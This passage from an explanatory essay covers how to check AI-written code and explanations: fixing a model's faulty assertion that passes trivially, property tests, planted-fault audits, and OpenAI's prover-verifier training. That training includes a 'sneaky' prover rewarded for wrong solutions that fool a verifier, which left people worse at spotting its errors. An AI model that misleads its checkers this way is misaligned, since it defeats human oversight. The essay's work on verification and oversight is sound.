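This check has two faults. Because it tests nothing unless `ret` is True, it passes whenever the answer is False, so a function that always returns False would pass every time. The condition `a != b` is there to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it also skips two separate numbers that happen to be equal. A corrected version compares positions in the list and tests both answers:

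```
close = any(abs(a - b) < threshold
            for i, a in enumerate(numbers)
            for b in numbers[i + 1:])
assert ret == close
```

Three cases with a threshold of 1 show the difference:

| Numbers | Function's answer | Correct? | Model's check | Corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 5.5 | True | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 5, 5.5 | False | No | Passes | Fails |
| 2, 2 | True | Yes | Fails | Passes |

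Once the check is right, it no longer matters whether the model that wrote the sentence was reliable. A computer can run the check on thousands of lists, or a proof can cover all of them. But somebody has to make sure the check means the same as the sentence. In the experiment, only 18% of the people who saw an incorrect assertion for this function noticed the error. Trying a few cases by hand, including a wrong answer and a pair of equal numbers, would have exposed both faults.

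For a function this small, the check is about as long as the code, but for a larger program it can be much shorter. A short program can test the claim that marital status never affects a loan decision by running each applicant's record twice, changing only marital status, and comparing the answers. This test would be just as short if the loan program had 50,000 lines. A single difference disproves the claim. If the answers match for 100,000 randomly chosen applicants, the lender can be 95% confident that marital status matters for fewer than about 3 in 100,000 similar applicants, though ruling out any effect would take a proof.

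### What the explanation leaves out

Checking an explanation's claims doesn't reveal omissions, because the check covers only what the explanation states. The report on the dosing program would pass any check of the rules it describes. A reader can reduce the risk of omissions by requiring the model to cover a fixed list of topics, such as every input file, every assumption and every task it couldn't finish. Someone who knows what could go wrong has to write that list.

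Another reply is that people can measure how well a model explains programs, even if they can't inspect the model itself. An auditor could plant one fault in each of 50 copies of a program, have the model explain every copy, and count how many explanations reveal the fault. If all 50 do, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than about 6% of such faults. The auditor should also include some copies without planted faults, since a model that reports faults everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score. This answers step 5 only partly, because the faults people think of planting may be easier to find than real ones. An auditor can also test a black box that makes the decisions itself, so this kind of measurement is not a reason to prefer a generated program.

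### Training models to write legibly

People can also train models to produce work that is easier to check, which could make both step 2 and step 4 less of a problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

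1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the process repeats.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting anything that merely sounds convincing. During training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training used only the small model's judgements. But they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same process also produced a model better at misleading people. Training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. Solutions from the model trained for legibility were easier to check but less often correct, and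 the researchers called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The method needs problems with known answers so that the training program can determine which solutions to reward. School mathematics has them, and so do programs with good tests or formal specifications. An explanation of a 50,000-line program can't be graded this way unless someone breaks the explanation into claims that a computer can check.

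Later work has applied legibility more directly to code. Gao and colleagues' method, for example, pushes a model towards better names, more comments and simpler branching. These changes may make a function easier to read, but the extra comments also give readers more claims to verify. A better test would be whether people find more planted faults in the resulting code, as in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, and whether they still do when the program is too long to read in a day.
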